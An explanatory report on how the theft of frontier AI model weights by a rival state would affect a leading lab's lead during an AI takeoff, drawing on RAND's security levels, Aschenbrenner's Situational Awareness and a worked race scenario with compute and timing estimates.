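# Theft of model weights in AI takeoff scenarios and its effect on the leader's lead

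## What stolen weights give a rival and what they leave behind

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and weight theft is the unauthorised copying of the file that holds them. Such a theft occurs in several forecasts of AI takeoff, the period when AI speeds up its own development and capabilities rise quickly. In these forecasts, one project (the leader) has the world's most capable model, a rival state (the thief) copies it, and the leader loses much of its lead. How much it loses, and for how long, depends on what the file contains and what the thief already has.

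Current AI models are neural networks, layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent those strengths. Training runs a huge number of examples through the network and adjusts the weights a little each time to improve the outputs. When training stops, the weights stop changing and are stored as a file. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on protecting data centres, describes the file's contents as massive matrices, which are very large tables of numbers. For a leading model, they fill terabytes. A copy run on suitable chips behaves just as the original does on the developer's machines.

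Stolen weights are valuable because training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Training runs have grown since. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, puts GPT-4's training at 2×10^25 arithmetic operations and that of its fictional successor Agent-1 at 4×10^27, two hundred times as many. A thief who copies Agent-1 doesn't have to do that training or repeat the failed experiments that came before it.

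There is little evidence about what would follow a theft of model weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case. RAND counts one leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, at least show what outsiders can technically do with a copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that outsiders can reuse, modify and adapt these models. Claims about what a state would do with a secret copy of the world's best model still rest on argument rather than evidence.

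### What the thief gains

With the weights and enough chips, the thief can run the model where the developer can't monitor it. The thief can also fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples) to suit its own purposes or to remove the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), calls this "immediate, deployable capability", which the thief gets without doing any further research.

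Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the model most worth stealing is one the leader uses internally and has not released, above all one that speeds up AI research. In his example, a thief deploys a stolen model that makes research five times faster and gets the same speedup in its own research. He doubts that a state could make money by selling access to a stolen model, since the original developer has more chips and lower costs. He also points out that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, a copy of the best model adds little to what anyone can download.

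That example overstates what the thief gains. A research multiplier describes a whole laboratory, including its chips, experiments and staff, and the weights are only one part of it. The same model gives a smaller boost to a project that can run fewer copies and test fewer of the ideas they produce. The point about unreleased models still holds, though, and it explains why forecasters worry more about a theft during takeoff than about one today. Once AI does much of the research, stealing a model gives the thief a research workforce as large as its chips can run.

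### What stays with the leader

Most obviously, stolen weights give a rival no additional compute, the processing power that chips supply. AI research needs chips to run the model, train successors and test ideas on a smaller scale. A thief with half the leader's chips can run about half as many copies of the model, and those copies compete with experiments for the same hardware. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the cost of running the model may by itself limit what a thief gains.

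The thief also does not get the material that produced the model. Training data are stored separately from the weights, and so are the environments, which are automatically scored tasks that developers use to train models by trial and error. A rival can replace some of this material. RAND observes that developers often scrape their data from public sources or buy them from commercial aggregators, and a rival can do the same. But it then has to repeat the cleaning and selection, which require much of the skill.

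A thief who takes the weights also leaves behind the staff's know-how. A finished model shows which choices worked but reveals almost nothing about the ones that failed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported $5.6 million of compute for the final training run of its V3 model, a figure that left out earlier research and test runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare this with an outside estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest how small a share of a laboratory's investment goes into a single run.

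Some of that knowledge may still leak through the weights. Banerjee notes that if a developer trained the model on internal documents, a thief could extract trade secrets by asking it questions. But he expects the weights alone to yield few research insights beyond the model's architecture, which is how its layers are arranged and connected.

Last, the leader keeps its next model. Its researchers may already be training a better model when the thief copies the current one, and the stolen weights contain none of that work. The thief has to build its own successor with its own chips and people, starting from a model that the leader is about to replace.

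### Running the file without the code

Weights are useless without a program that puts each number in its place. RAND lists only two things a thief needs besides the file: compute to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which RAND says the thief might infer from the structure of the weights.

*How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a forum thread, discusses how hard it would be to reconstruct a model from its weights. One participant points out that the file would at least list the tables of numbers and their sizes, probably with informative names. If the network used a standard activation function (the small formula that each unit applies to its input), the thief could try the known ones and see which gave the best results. Another participant, who is less optimistic, guesses that reconstruction from only a long list of named tables could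 take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many unpublished new techniques the design contained. He recalls that Google's Gemma took a fair amount of effort to get working properly, even with a paper describing the model and a faulty implementation to start from.

That range is too wide to be a useful estimate. It also assumes a theft of the weights without any code, which the same participant thinks is unrealistic because anyone able to take the weights could very likely take some of the code too. RAND's reasoning supports this view, since the architecture is much less information than the weights, far more employees need to know it, and an engineer can memorize it. The servers that run a model also have to hold software that can run it. Missing code would therefore probably delay the thief but not defeat the theft. It may also make the model less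 efficient to run, because leading developers have unpublished methods for running a model efficiently across many chips, and a thief without them can run fewer copies on the same hardware.

### Four ways a lead can shrink

Weight theft is one of four ways a rival can catch up, and discussions of "theft" often conflate them. It raises the rival's capability in a single step, but the stolen copy then becomes outdated as the leader keeps improving its own models.

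Stolen algorithmic secrets help a rival more slowly than stolen weights do, but for longer. These secrets are unpublished methods for training and running better models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their benefit a "generative advantage", because a thief can apply the same method to successive generations of models. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to make a model more helpful. A rival that had learned of it before publication would have had no model to deploy, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on. The benefit can be large if the rival has the compute, data and engineers to use the method. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a project whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly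 three times the chips to match its rival.

Secrets are also far easier to smuggle out than weights. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Dean (2025) compares about two terabytes of weights with about one kilobyte of important secrets a month. He calls the difference a factor of a million, but his figures make it about two billion. Either way, limiting how much data can leave a building does not stop an employee from memorising secrets and leaving with them.

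A rival can distill a model without breaking in. It sends the model large numbers of questions, often through the interface that paying customers use, and trains its own model on the answers, as in the distillation campaigns of 2026. This gives the rival some of the model's ability without its weights. Because the rival needs the model's answers, it can't distill a model that the leader keeps for internal use unless the outputs leak.

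The remaining channel is chips, which a rival may buy, rent, smuggle or manufacture. Weights and secrets are useful only with hardware, so more chips raise the value of any the rival has obtained. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the training compute of leading models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have added about threefold. On those figures, hardware has contributed more to recent progress than ideas have, so a rival that steals every secret but cannot get more chips still lacks the larger source of progress.

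### RAND's security levels

Whether a thief succeeds depends on how much it is willing to spend and on the developer's defenses. Most writing on the subject uses a scale from RAND's 2024 report, which defines each security level (SL) by the strongest kind of operation a system at that level should withstand.

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
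| SL2 | Professional, opportunistic hackers | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | About 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | About 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The figures for people and money at SL3 describe outside groups. A disgruntled senior researcher has far fewer resources but starts with access, and RAND groups the two together because defending against either takes a similar investment. SL5-type operations have a hundred times the budget of SL4-type ones. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of the SL5 type. Even SL5 security does not guarantee protection. RAND says an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed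 to thwart" most SL5-type operations, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same hedge.

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Dean similarly placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 at the end of 2024, and Google perhaps at SL3. Both are outsiders' judgments and are now old, but by these estimates the laboratories were then at least one full level short of being able to stop an ordinary state operation.

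A developer may guard its weights well and its secrets badly, so Dean splits the security scale in two. For weights, a given level means a 95% chance of withstanding an attacker of that class who tries to steal the model in under two months. For secrets, it means the same chance of keeping that attacker from learning more than a tenth of the month's most important ten kilobytes of information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar division and note that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights. A rival could then learn how to build the leader's best model even if it couldn't steal the weights.

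### Two ways to measure a lead

A calendar lead is the number of months the rival takes to reach the leader's present capability. AI 2027 places the other AI companies three to nine months behind its fictional leader, OpenBrain. Outside fiction, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

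A capability lead is how much better the leader's model is than a rival's at a given moment. It is convenient to measure this lead in months of progress at the pace of human researchers without AI help. If AI makes a project's research three times as fast, the project makes three months of this progress in every calendar month.

The two measures diverge as soon as progress speeds up. Suppose a rival is behind by twelve months of progress at human pace. If it advances at that pace, it needs a year to reach the leader's current position. If both projects speed up to four times that pace, the leader's model is still better by the same twelve months of progress, but the rival needs only three calendar months to reach that position. A plan based on "a one-year lead" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the year measures progress or calendar time.

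Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that one project might gain the power to dominate the world even if AI advanced without sudden jumps. Within a few months he realised that a key argument was flawed. He explained the flaw in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* and recommended against including the original in a yearly review. Leads measured in clock time tend to shrink as general progress accelerates, most of all when the leader relies on public discoveries. A project that makes a tenth of its advances in-house and takes the rest from public work pulls ahead slowly in ideas while its lead in months shrinks quickly.

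When research is automated, however, a better model does research faster, which yields a better model sooner, so Dean expects a lead in research speed to compound. A six-month lead that hardly matters while humans do the research could matter a great deal once models do it.

### The gap after a theft

A simple model brings these pieces together. It measures the gap in human-pace months and has two stages.

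At the theft, the old gap stops mattering. The new one equals whatever progress the leader has made since it finished the stolen version, plus whatever it gains while the thief gets the copy running. From then on, the gap changes each month by the difference between the two paces:

gap = progress since the stolen version + (leader's pace × delay) + (leader's pace − thief's pace) × months since the copy began running

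If a thief copies the leader's newest model, the first term is zero. Suppose the leader's research runs at a pace of 3. The thief needs one month to get the model working and then proceeds at a pace of 1.5, because it has the same model but fewer chips and a weaker research operation. When the copy starts up, the gap is 3 × 1 = 3 months of human-pace progress. Six months later, it is 3 × 1 + (3 − 1.5) × 6 = 12 months. At a pace of 1.5, the thief would then need eight calendar months to reach the position the leader holds at that point.

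Suppose the rival had also been twelve months behind on the day of the theft. Seven months later it is twelve months behind again. Without the stolen model, the rival might have continued at a pace of 1 against the leader's 3, and the gap would have grown to 12 + (3−1)×7 = 26 months. The theft therefore gained the rival fourteen months of progress, even though the leader recovered its old margin.

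The result depends most on the difference in pace. If the thief matched the leader's pace of 3, the gap would stay at three months indefinitely, and a slightly faster thief would eventually overtake the leader. The age of the stolen version also matters. If the leader had finished it two months before the theft and kept up the same pace, the gap would be six months wider throughout.

The model allows for only one theft, though a second would reset the gap again. Banerjee suggests that a thief might get only one chance because the leader would tighten its security afterwards, but he adds that many chances would not surprise him. The model also leaves out sabotage, which either side could use to slow the other without improving anything of its own. Thiergart regards sabotage as the greater danger once AI does much of the research, because even a short interruption then might make a project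 lose its place permanently.

It also assumes that both projects progress at a constant pace. In practice each would speed up as its models improved, which favours whichever project is already faster. Diminishing returns work against the leader. If each advance is harder to find than the last, the leader slows down first, while the thief is still pursuing advances that the leader has shown are possible.

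## Situational Awareness: theft as the way the lead is lost

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the future of AI. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to include AI that can do an expert researcher's job, could plausibly arrive by 2027. He thought superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, might follow within a year or so. *Situational Awareness* argues that the United States and its allies must get there before China. Its security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, argues that American laboratories are ahead and that China would most likely stay in the race by stealing from them.

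### Secrets now, weights later

Aschenbrenner argues that a laboratory has to protect both its algorithmic secrets and its model weights, but on different deadlines. Algorithmic secrets need protection immediately, because researchers are already developing the methods that will produce AGI. Weights need protection once the model is worth stealing, and he concedes that a copy of GPT-4 would do little for China without the recipe behind it. But preparation for weight security must also begin immediately, since he expects it to require new hardware and redesigned data centres. A leader that reached the edge of superintelligence without these defences would have to either carry on and let a thief take each new model, or stop until the defences were ready and perhaps lose the lead that way.

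He measures the value of secrets by how many extra chips would give the same gain. Like Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, he estimates that better algorithms bring a roughly threefold gain each year. At that rate, two years of unpublished progress is equivalent to having a cluster (the linked chips on which a developer trains a model) about ten times as large, and four years to one a hundred times as large. He guesses that US export controls on advanced chips raise computing costs for Chinese laboratories about threefold, so by his estimates a leak of one year's methods would cancel the effect of the controls.

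He also thought that more chips would soon stop being enough, because developers were running out of internet text to train on, a limit he calls the data wall. He expected them to get past it with new methods, above all reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A rival without those methods would not get past the data wall, however many chips it had.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner distinguishes the recipe for a model, such as its architecture, from the engineering skill needed to run a huge training job. He argues that Chinese companies could use a stolen recipe because they already have engineers with that skill, and that the recipe is short enough to explain in an hour's phone call.

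### A second intelligence explosion

Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research, just as the leader is about to put it to work. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he describes an AI researcher's job as reading papers, thinking of experiments, running them and interpreting the results, all on a computer. Once a model can do this, its owner can run as many copies as its chips allow, and he estimates that a leading laboratory's chips could support the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. The copies find better algorithms, which make the next model more capable and let each copy run on less compute, so research speeds up again. He expects this loop, the intelligence explosion, to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

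China could use the stolen weights to start its own loop even if it had been far behind, and then, Situational Awareness says, "Any lead the US had would vanish." China might even finish first, since it might take fewer precautions.

The effect of a theft depends heavily on when it happens. In a slower version of Aschenbrenner's forecast, AI makes research 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026–27, more than 3 times in 2027–28 and at least 10 times in 2028–29. Until the last stage, humans still do the work that the models can't, and this slows everything else, so a thief who copied an earlier model would need a strong research team of its own to get much from it. The leader's weights are also hardest to guard when they are most valuable. Aschenbrenner points out that a laboratory would want to run its automated researchers on the large fleets of chips that normally serve customers, and he worries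 that those fleets will be much less protected than the training clusters.

Situational Awareness compares stealing the weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos, and says an adversary could match trillions of dollars of investment by stealing one file. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a stolen bomb works without the factory that built it, but stolen weights don't come with chips. Much of the investment would go on chips and the buildings and power stations they need.

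### Where the thief would get its chips

Aschenbrenner argues that China could build the computing clusters it needs. By 2024 it seemed able to make chips on a 7-nanometre process, which Nvidia had used for its A100. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B had two to three times worse performance per dollar than an equivalent Nvidia chip. He argued that China could absorb the extra cost, because fabricating the logic chip accounts for less than 5% of what Nvidia charges for a processor, and processors make up only 50–60% of the cost of a data centre. For the largest clusters, he expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips. A trillion-dollar cluster would need about 100 gigawatts, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the entire United States has.

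He was less sure how many chips China could make, calling it a critical open question. Analysts disagreed about how many usable chips the 7-nanometre lines produced. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026), an evaluation whose analysis was largely produced by the AI model Claude, credits him with being right about the 7-nanometre chips and the power. A commenter on the same page saw little or no sign of the national mobilisation that the argument also needs. The commenter's impression was that Chinese spending on AI was tiny next to American spending, and that Beijing was discouraging imports of Nvidia's chips. So China had shown that it could make such chips, but not that it would make enough to match the leader. *AI 2027*, published the year after *Situational Awareness*, gives its thief far less compute than its leader.

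The theft could still be decisive if a stolen model could improve itself on modest compute. Aschenbrenner calls the shortage of chips for experiments the most important bottleneck in an intelligence explosion. He accepts that a million times more research effort won't make progress a million times as fast, and settles on at least ten times as fast. Automated researchers could learn a lot from small experiments. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was trained on eight chips in a few days. Checking code carefully before each run might also cut the compute needed by a factor of three to ten.

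The counterargument Aschenbrenner considers best comes from his friend James Bradbury. Universities employ tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers, yet they contribute little to the leading models, which Bradbury attributes to a lack of chips. Part of Aschenbrenner's reply is that academics don't know what the laboratories have learned about training such models. That may be right, but a thief with only the weights wouldn't know it either, which is a problem for his theft scenario. The thief's copies of the model also couldn't study every experiment the laboratory had run, and the ability to do so is one of his reasons for thinking automated researchers would use compute so well. To get the full effect, the thief would also need the laboratory's secrets, though Aschenbrenner does expect China to have them.

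A standard formula from economics shows how much depends on the bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies it to AI research. With the two inputs weighted equally, it reads:

pace = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

For a laboratory staffed by humans, compute and labour are both set to 1, which gives a research pace of 1. The parameter ρ measures how well extra labour can make up for scarce compute, and the further it falls below zero, the worse the bottleneck. In Forethought's example ρ is −0.2, and the pace cannot exceed about 32, however many researchers the laboratory adds. A million times the labour gives a pace of about 24. A thief with a third of the leader's chips can run a third as many copies of the model and a third as many experiments, so its pace is also a third of the leader's, or about 8.

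On those assumptions, Aschenbrenner is right that a thief could start its own intelligence explosion without matching the leader's chips. But it would run at a third of the leader's pace, so the lead would start growing again from the day of the theft. If ρ were −1, neither would have an intelligence explosion, because the leader's pace could never exceed 2 and the thief's would stay below 1.

Aschenbrenner considered the same three-to-one ratio in an interview that month on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024). The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why the ratio of compute should matter if there is some threshold for an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner said that 33 million extremely capable AI scientists might be enough to invent new biological weapons. If so, a thief can be dangerous without catching up. That is easier to defend than the claim that the whole lead would vanish,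 but it concerns weapons and has little bearing on who is ahead.

### The lead as a safety margin

Aschenbrenner argues that theft does harm even if the leader still finishes first, because it shrinks the lead that would let the leader slow down. A project with a lead of one or two years could, in his words, "cash in" part of it by stopping for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure that its models are under control, or by moving a large share of its chips from improving models to safety research. With a lead of one or two months, almost any useful pause would put the rival in front. Both sides would believe that reaching superintelligence even slightly earlier could bring a decisive military advantage, so he expects that neither would stop.

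With the speed-up he describes, a theft could turn the longer lead into the shorter one. Suppose a rival is two years behind at the human pace of progress and steals a model that makes its research ten times as fast. Even if the model gave it no other head start, the rival would reach the leader's present position in about two and a half months.

But the two-year margin belongs to the country, and using it would take a single national project or an agreement among the companies. In early 2025, Miles Brundage observed in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main contest over large language models. An American company that stopped for six months would lose its place to another American company, regardless of what China had stolen. Aschenbrenner does expect the government to take charge of AGI development. If it doesn't,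 perfect security would keep China behind but still leave each company little room to pause.

### The forecast of a leak

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that American laboratories would develop the key breakthroughs for AGI in the next 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026, and promptly leak them to China. He thought this would not require sophisticated espionage, because thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and the companies did almost no background checks. The Washington Times (2024) reported similar findings that month from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies. Its chief executive described laboratory staff taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work.

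There is no public proof that a leak of this kind happened, but that is weak evidence against one, since a successful spy leaves the victim unaware. The best-documented case is older than the forecast. In 2022 and 2023 Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, pasted confidential files into a notes app on his work laptop, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. A US jury convicted him in January 2026. The case shows how weak the safeguards against theft were, but the material included designs for Google's AI chips, and no one has suggested that it contained a new route to AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judges that China and other powers have "likely penetrated" the American laboratories, and Harris's evaluation finds security about as inadequate in 2026 as Aschenbrenner had described it. Both assess how easily a spy could get in, and neither identifies a breakthrough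 that reached China this way.

One important method did reach China within the window. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that reinforcement learning could teach a model, o1, to reason at length before answering. A few months later DeepSeek released R1, which used a similar approach. This is very close to the advance Aschenbrenner had in mind when he told Patel that China would be stuck at the data wall if it couldn't steal the way past it. Some people suspected DeepSeek of distilling o1, but Brundage hadn't seen conclusive evidence of that. He also noted that R1 was still weaker than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks.

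Patel had raised this possibility in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview. He argued that when the next step in a technology is fairly obvious, several teams tend to find it at about the same time, as happened with the light bulb. He asked why Chinese researchers would be able to work out the engineering of huge training runs but not the new method. Aschenbrenner said he didn't know, but told a story from the Second World War. Enrico Fermi had found that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor, and his colleagues persuaded him not to publish. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and, with no published result to correct them, turned to heavy water, which helped doom their project. Secrecy can therefore delay a rival by years if the secret would have corrected the rival's mistake, but DeepSeek had made no such mistake about reinforcement learning.

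*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a review written with AI assistance, reports that by June 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were about three to six months behind the leading closed ones. It concludes that locking down the laboratories "buys time, not denial". I don't think this would trouble Aschenbrenner much, since his aim was to gain time.

A lead of three to six months is longer than the one or two months Aschenbrenner feared, but much shorter than the one or two years he hoped for. The comparison covers only released models. Covino and Delaney, in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, cite estimates that China was seven to ten months behind after DeepSeek's success. They think American investment and chip controls could maintain or widen that gap if companies can protect their unreleased models.

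### If secrets can't be kept

If methods spread this easily, guarding the weights may not preserve much of a lead, because stealing them only saves a rival the work of training its own model. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* takes roughly this view of the present race. It argues that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen by its spies, so a model's quality depends primarily on training compute. On this account, the American lead depends on chips, and leaked secrets do little to change it.

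Brundage agrees that most secrets are too costly to protect, but he concludes that what matters in the end is who has the most capable weights, because a secret is useful only when someone uses it on chips to make better weights or get more out of existing ones. Weights are much easier to guard because the file is large and almost nobody, even inside the company, needs direct access to it to use the model. A data centre could let questions and answers through and limit everything else. Guarding the weights helps most against a rival that has enough chips to run a leading model but not enough to train one. A rival with as many chips as the leader could use leaked methods to train its own.

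Aschenbrenner and Brundage also disagree about how much strong security would slow research. Aschenbrenner argues that a country that accepts a 10% slowdown keeps an advantage worth 90% of its research speed, while a country that lets everything leak keeps none. The claim that leaks would leave no advantage assumes that theft is instant and complete, and that chips make no difference. Brundage thinks the most drastic measures could slow research by far more than 10%. American laboratories depend on many people who are not citizens, so requiring security clearances for everyone could drive out the talent that produced the lead.

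Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more hopeful about secrets than Brundage and call the problem "not intractable". But the experts they consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker. Stopping the most capable states could require isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and some of these measures would take years to prepare. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also treat weight security as the foundation for protecting secrets, because access to a model's weights can reveal some of the methods behind it. That makes Aschenbrenner's timetable hard to carry out, since he wants the secrets safe years before the weights.

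## A worked race between a leader and a thief with one-fifth of the compute

Aschenbrenner argued that the theft of an automated AI researcher would wipe out the American lead, but he did not work out how many months the thief would then need. Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, put numbers on a similar theft in an informal comment on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. He was writing in a personal capacity and offered the scenario only as one that "doesn't seem that crazy", but he gave enough numbers for readers to check whether his conclusion follows.

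### The race on central estimates

The leader, a company or a country, has a model named Agent-GPT-7 that automates about 90% of the tasks in AI research (Levin first wrote 99%, then lowered it). If the leader uses all its compute, Agent-GPT-7 can help it train a significantly better model, Agent-GPT-8, in four months. Four months later it has Agent-GPT-9, which is more or less superintelligent.

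The thief gets Agent-GPT-7's weights, and the leader knows about the theft. Because the thief has a fifth of the compute, Levin assumes that each of the next two steps takes it five times as long as the leader, or 20 months. Without the weights, the thief would have needed about 18 months to build a model as good as Agent-GPT-7 before starting those two steps.

| | Has Agent-GPT-7 or its equal | Has Agent-GPT-8 or its equal | Has superintelligence | Gap to the leader at the finish |
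|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Month 0 | Month 4 | Month 8 | – |
| Thief with the weights | Month 0 | Month 20 | Month 40 | 32 months |
| Same rival without them | Month 18 | Month 38 | Month 58 | 50 months |

So the thief finishes 32 months after the leader, a total that Levin doesn't work out. The theft saves the thief the 18 months it would have needed to reach the starting point, but doesn't speed up its progress afterwards. When the leader reaches superintelligence, the thief is two-fifths of the way through its first step.

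A later theft would help the thief more. If the thief copied Agent-GPT-8 on the day the leader finished training it, the thief would have only one step left and would finish in month 24, which is 16 months behind the leader.

### Twelve months of slack

Levin worries about how the theft affects the leader's plans. Neither side knows how long the steps will take, so he gives each side 80% confidence ranges. The leader expects each of its own steps to take 2 to 8 months, while the thief, which knows less about the leader's project, estimates 1 to 16. The thief expects each of its own steps to take 10 to 40 months, and the leader estimates 5 to 80.

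Levin introduces the ranges for the thief's steps with the word "symmetrically", which seems to mean that each side knows its own project best. The ranges can look swapped because he gives 10 to 40 months, five times the leader's 2 to 8, as the thief's estimate rather than the leader's. He then mistakenly writes that the leader thinks it has 5 to 80 months before the thief reaches superintelligence, and that the thief expects the leader to get there in 1 to 16. Those ranges are for a single step, and superintelligence is two steps away.

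The error also affects Levin's main result. A cautious leader plans for the fastest rival it thinks plausible. If the weights are safe, Levin says, that rival needs 12 months to build its own Agent-GPT-7 (he puts the range at 12 to 24) and another 5 to reach superintelligence, so the leader can count on 17 months. If the rival has the weights, the leader can count on only 5. With both steps included, the figures should be 22 months and 10. The theft shortens the leader's time by 12 months under either set of figures.

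The correction changes how much compute the leader can divert to safety work. If the leader had only 5 months before its rival finished, it might lose even at full speed, with its own work taking the expected 8 months. With 10 months, it could divert a fifth of its compute and finish just in time. With 22 months, it could divert nearly two-thirds. (Levin's uncorrected 17 months would allow 53%, which fits his remark that the leader could spend more than half its compute on alignment and safety.) If the leader's own steps went slowly and took 16 months in total, it would finish 6 months ahead of the fastest plausible rival if that rival had to build its own Agent-GPT-7, but 6 months behind if the rival had stolen the weights.

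Levin wants those months mainly for negotiation. The two sides can't reliably verify promises such as spending half their compute on safety testing, and he hopes the leader could use the time to develop a way to do so, along with credible terms for sharing benefits and power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain why more AI labour can't easily replace such time. Legislation and public deliberation are slow and can't be sped up at will. Faster development also hurts safety research, because researchers have less time to learn from each model before a more capable one replaces it. At full speed, the leader has four months with Agent-GPT-8 before its successor arrives, but it would have eleven if the same programme were spread evenly over 22 months.

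A leader can lose these months, the safety margin that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect, and still be almost certain to finish first. Levin assumes that whoever is in charge sees a rival's superintelligence as better than extinction, "but maybe not by that much", so such a leader would be reluctant to use up a short lead by being cautious. In AI 2027, a two-month lead serves as an argument against pausing.

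### The thief's chances

Levin's numbers don't quite support his claim that both sides consider it easily possible, well within their 80% ranges, for the thief to finish first. Suppose each side thinks a project is equally likely to take twice as long as expected or half as long, treats its errors about the two projects as unrelated, and assumes that a project that is slow on one step will be equally slow on the next. Both sides should then give the thief about a 9% chance of finishing first. This calculation isn't in the thread, and other assumptions would change the result somewhat. A 9% chance of a disaster close to extinction is still enough to make a government hurry.

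Even 9% is probably too high, because much of the uncertainty is about how hard the research is, and both sides have the same model and face the same research. If a step takes the leader 8 months rather than 4, it should take the thief 40 rather than 20, so the leader stays in front. The thief could win only if it had something the leader doesn't know about, such as hidden chips or a much better method, or if the leader slowed down.

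That last possibility is why it matters that the leader knows about the theft, even though knowing also makes Levin's leader rush. A leader that doesn't know might plan on having 22 months, use 20 of them, and be overtaken by a thief who needed only 15.

### If compute matters less

All of this assumes that each step takes five times as long with a fifth of the compute. That is right if a step consists mainly of one huge training run, since the number of operations is fixed and fewer chips take proportionally longer to do them. It is less obviously right for the research before the run, because copies of a model working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. A project with a fifth as many copies might therefore get more than a fifth as much done.

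Suppose that time is inversely proportional to the square root of compute. A thief with a fifth of the leader's chips then needs √5, or about 2.2, times as long as the leader. The table compares this with Levin's assumption and with the extreme case in which compute makes no difference. The 20-month step and the other inputs come from Levin; the remaining figures were calculated for this report. The last column uses the same assumptions as the 9% estimate above.

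| How a step's length depends on compute | Thief's time per step | Gap after the theft | Gap without the theft | Chance that the thief finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversely | 20 months | 32 months | 50 months | 9% |
| Inversely with the square root | 9 months | 10 months | 28 months | 25% |
| Not at all | 4 months | None | 18 months | 50% |

With the square root, the leader still wins on central estimates, but by 10 months instead of 32. Its worst case gets much worse, because the fastest plausible thief would now finish in 4.5 months with the stolen weights, compared with 16.5 without them. These figures are very close to Levin's 5 and 17, so his slip gives roughly the right answer if compute matters less than he assumed.

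There is some evidence that compute matters a good deal when AI systems improve other AI systems. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, a newsletter on AI research, reports results on PostTrainBench, a test of how well an AI system can improve an open-weight model. A thief would have to do much the same with a stolen one. Locus, an automated researcher from the start-up Intology, scored 44.7%, ahead of the other AI agents tested, but it needed huge amounts of compute to beat the human baseline. We can't tell from this result whether time falls in proportion to compute or more slowly. But it is evidence against the bottom row of the table, and training a new generation of models should depend on compute even more than this kind of improvement does.

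Another participant in the thread points out that a model this capable would probably find ways to drastically reduce the compute needed for training, which would help the thief get by with fewer chips. But the leader has the same model, more copies of it and the same reason to look for savings. If both sides cut the compute needed for each step to a fifth, the leader would finish in 1.6 months and the thief in 8. The thief would still take five times as long, although the gap would shrink from 32 months to 6.4. On Levin's assumption, the gap is always four times the leader's remaining time, so a faster takeoff gives the leader a shorter lead in calendar months.

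Levin accepts that theft matters less if it takes a lot of compute to get from automated research to an AI that could cause a global catastrophe.

### A theft just before the lab is secured

Another participant in the thread describes a theft scenario that doesn't depend on competing estimates. A company with weak security develops a model that makes AI research about ten times as fast, mainly to make money and despite the risk of theft. China steals the model immediately. Shortly afterwards, the US government secures the company, which protects later models, but China's research is now much faster. To stay ahead, the government races to develop AI far more capable than humans.

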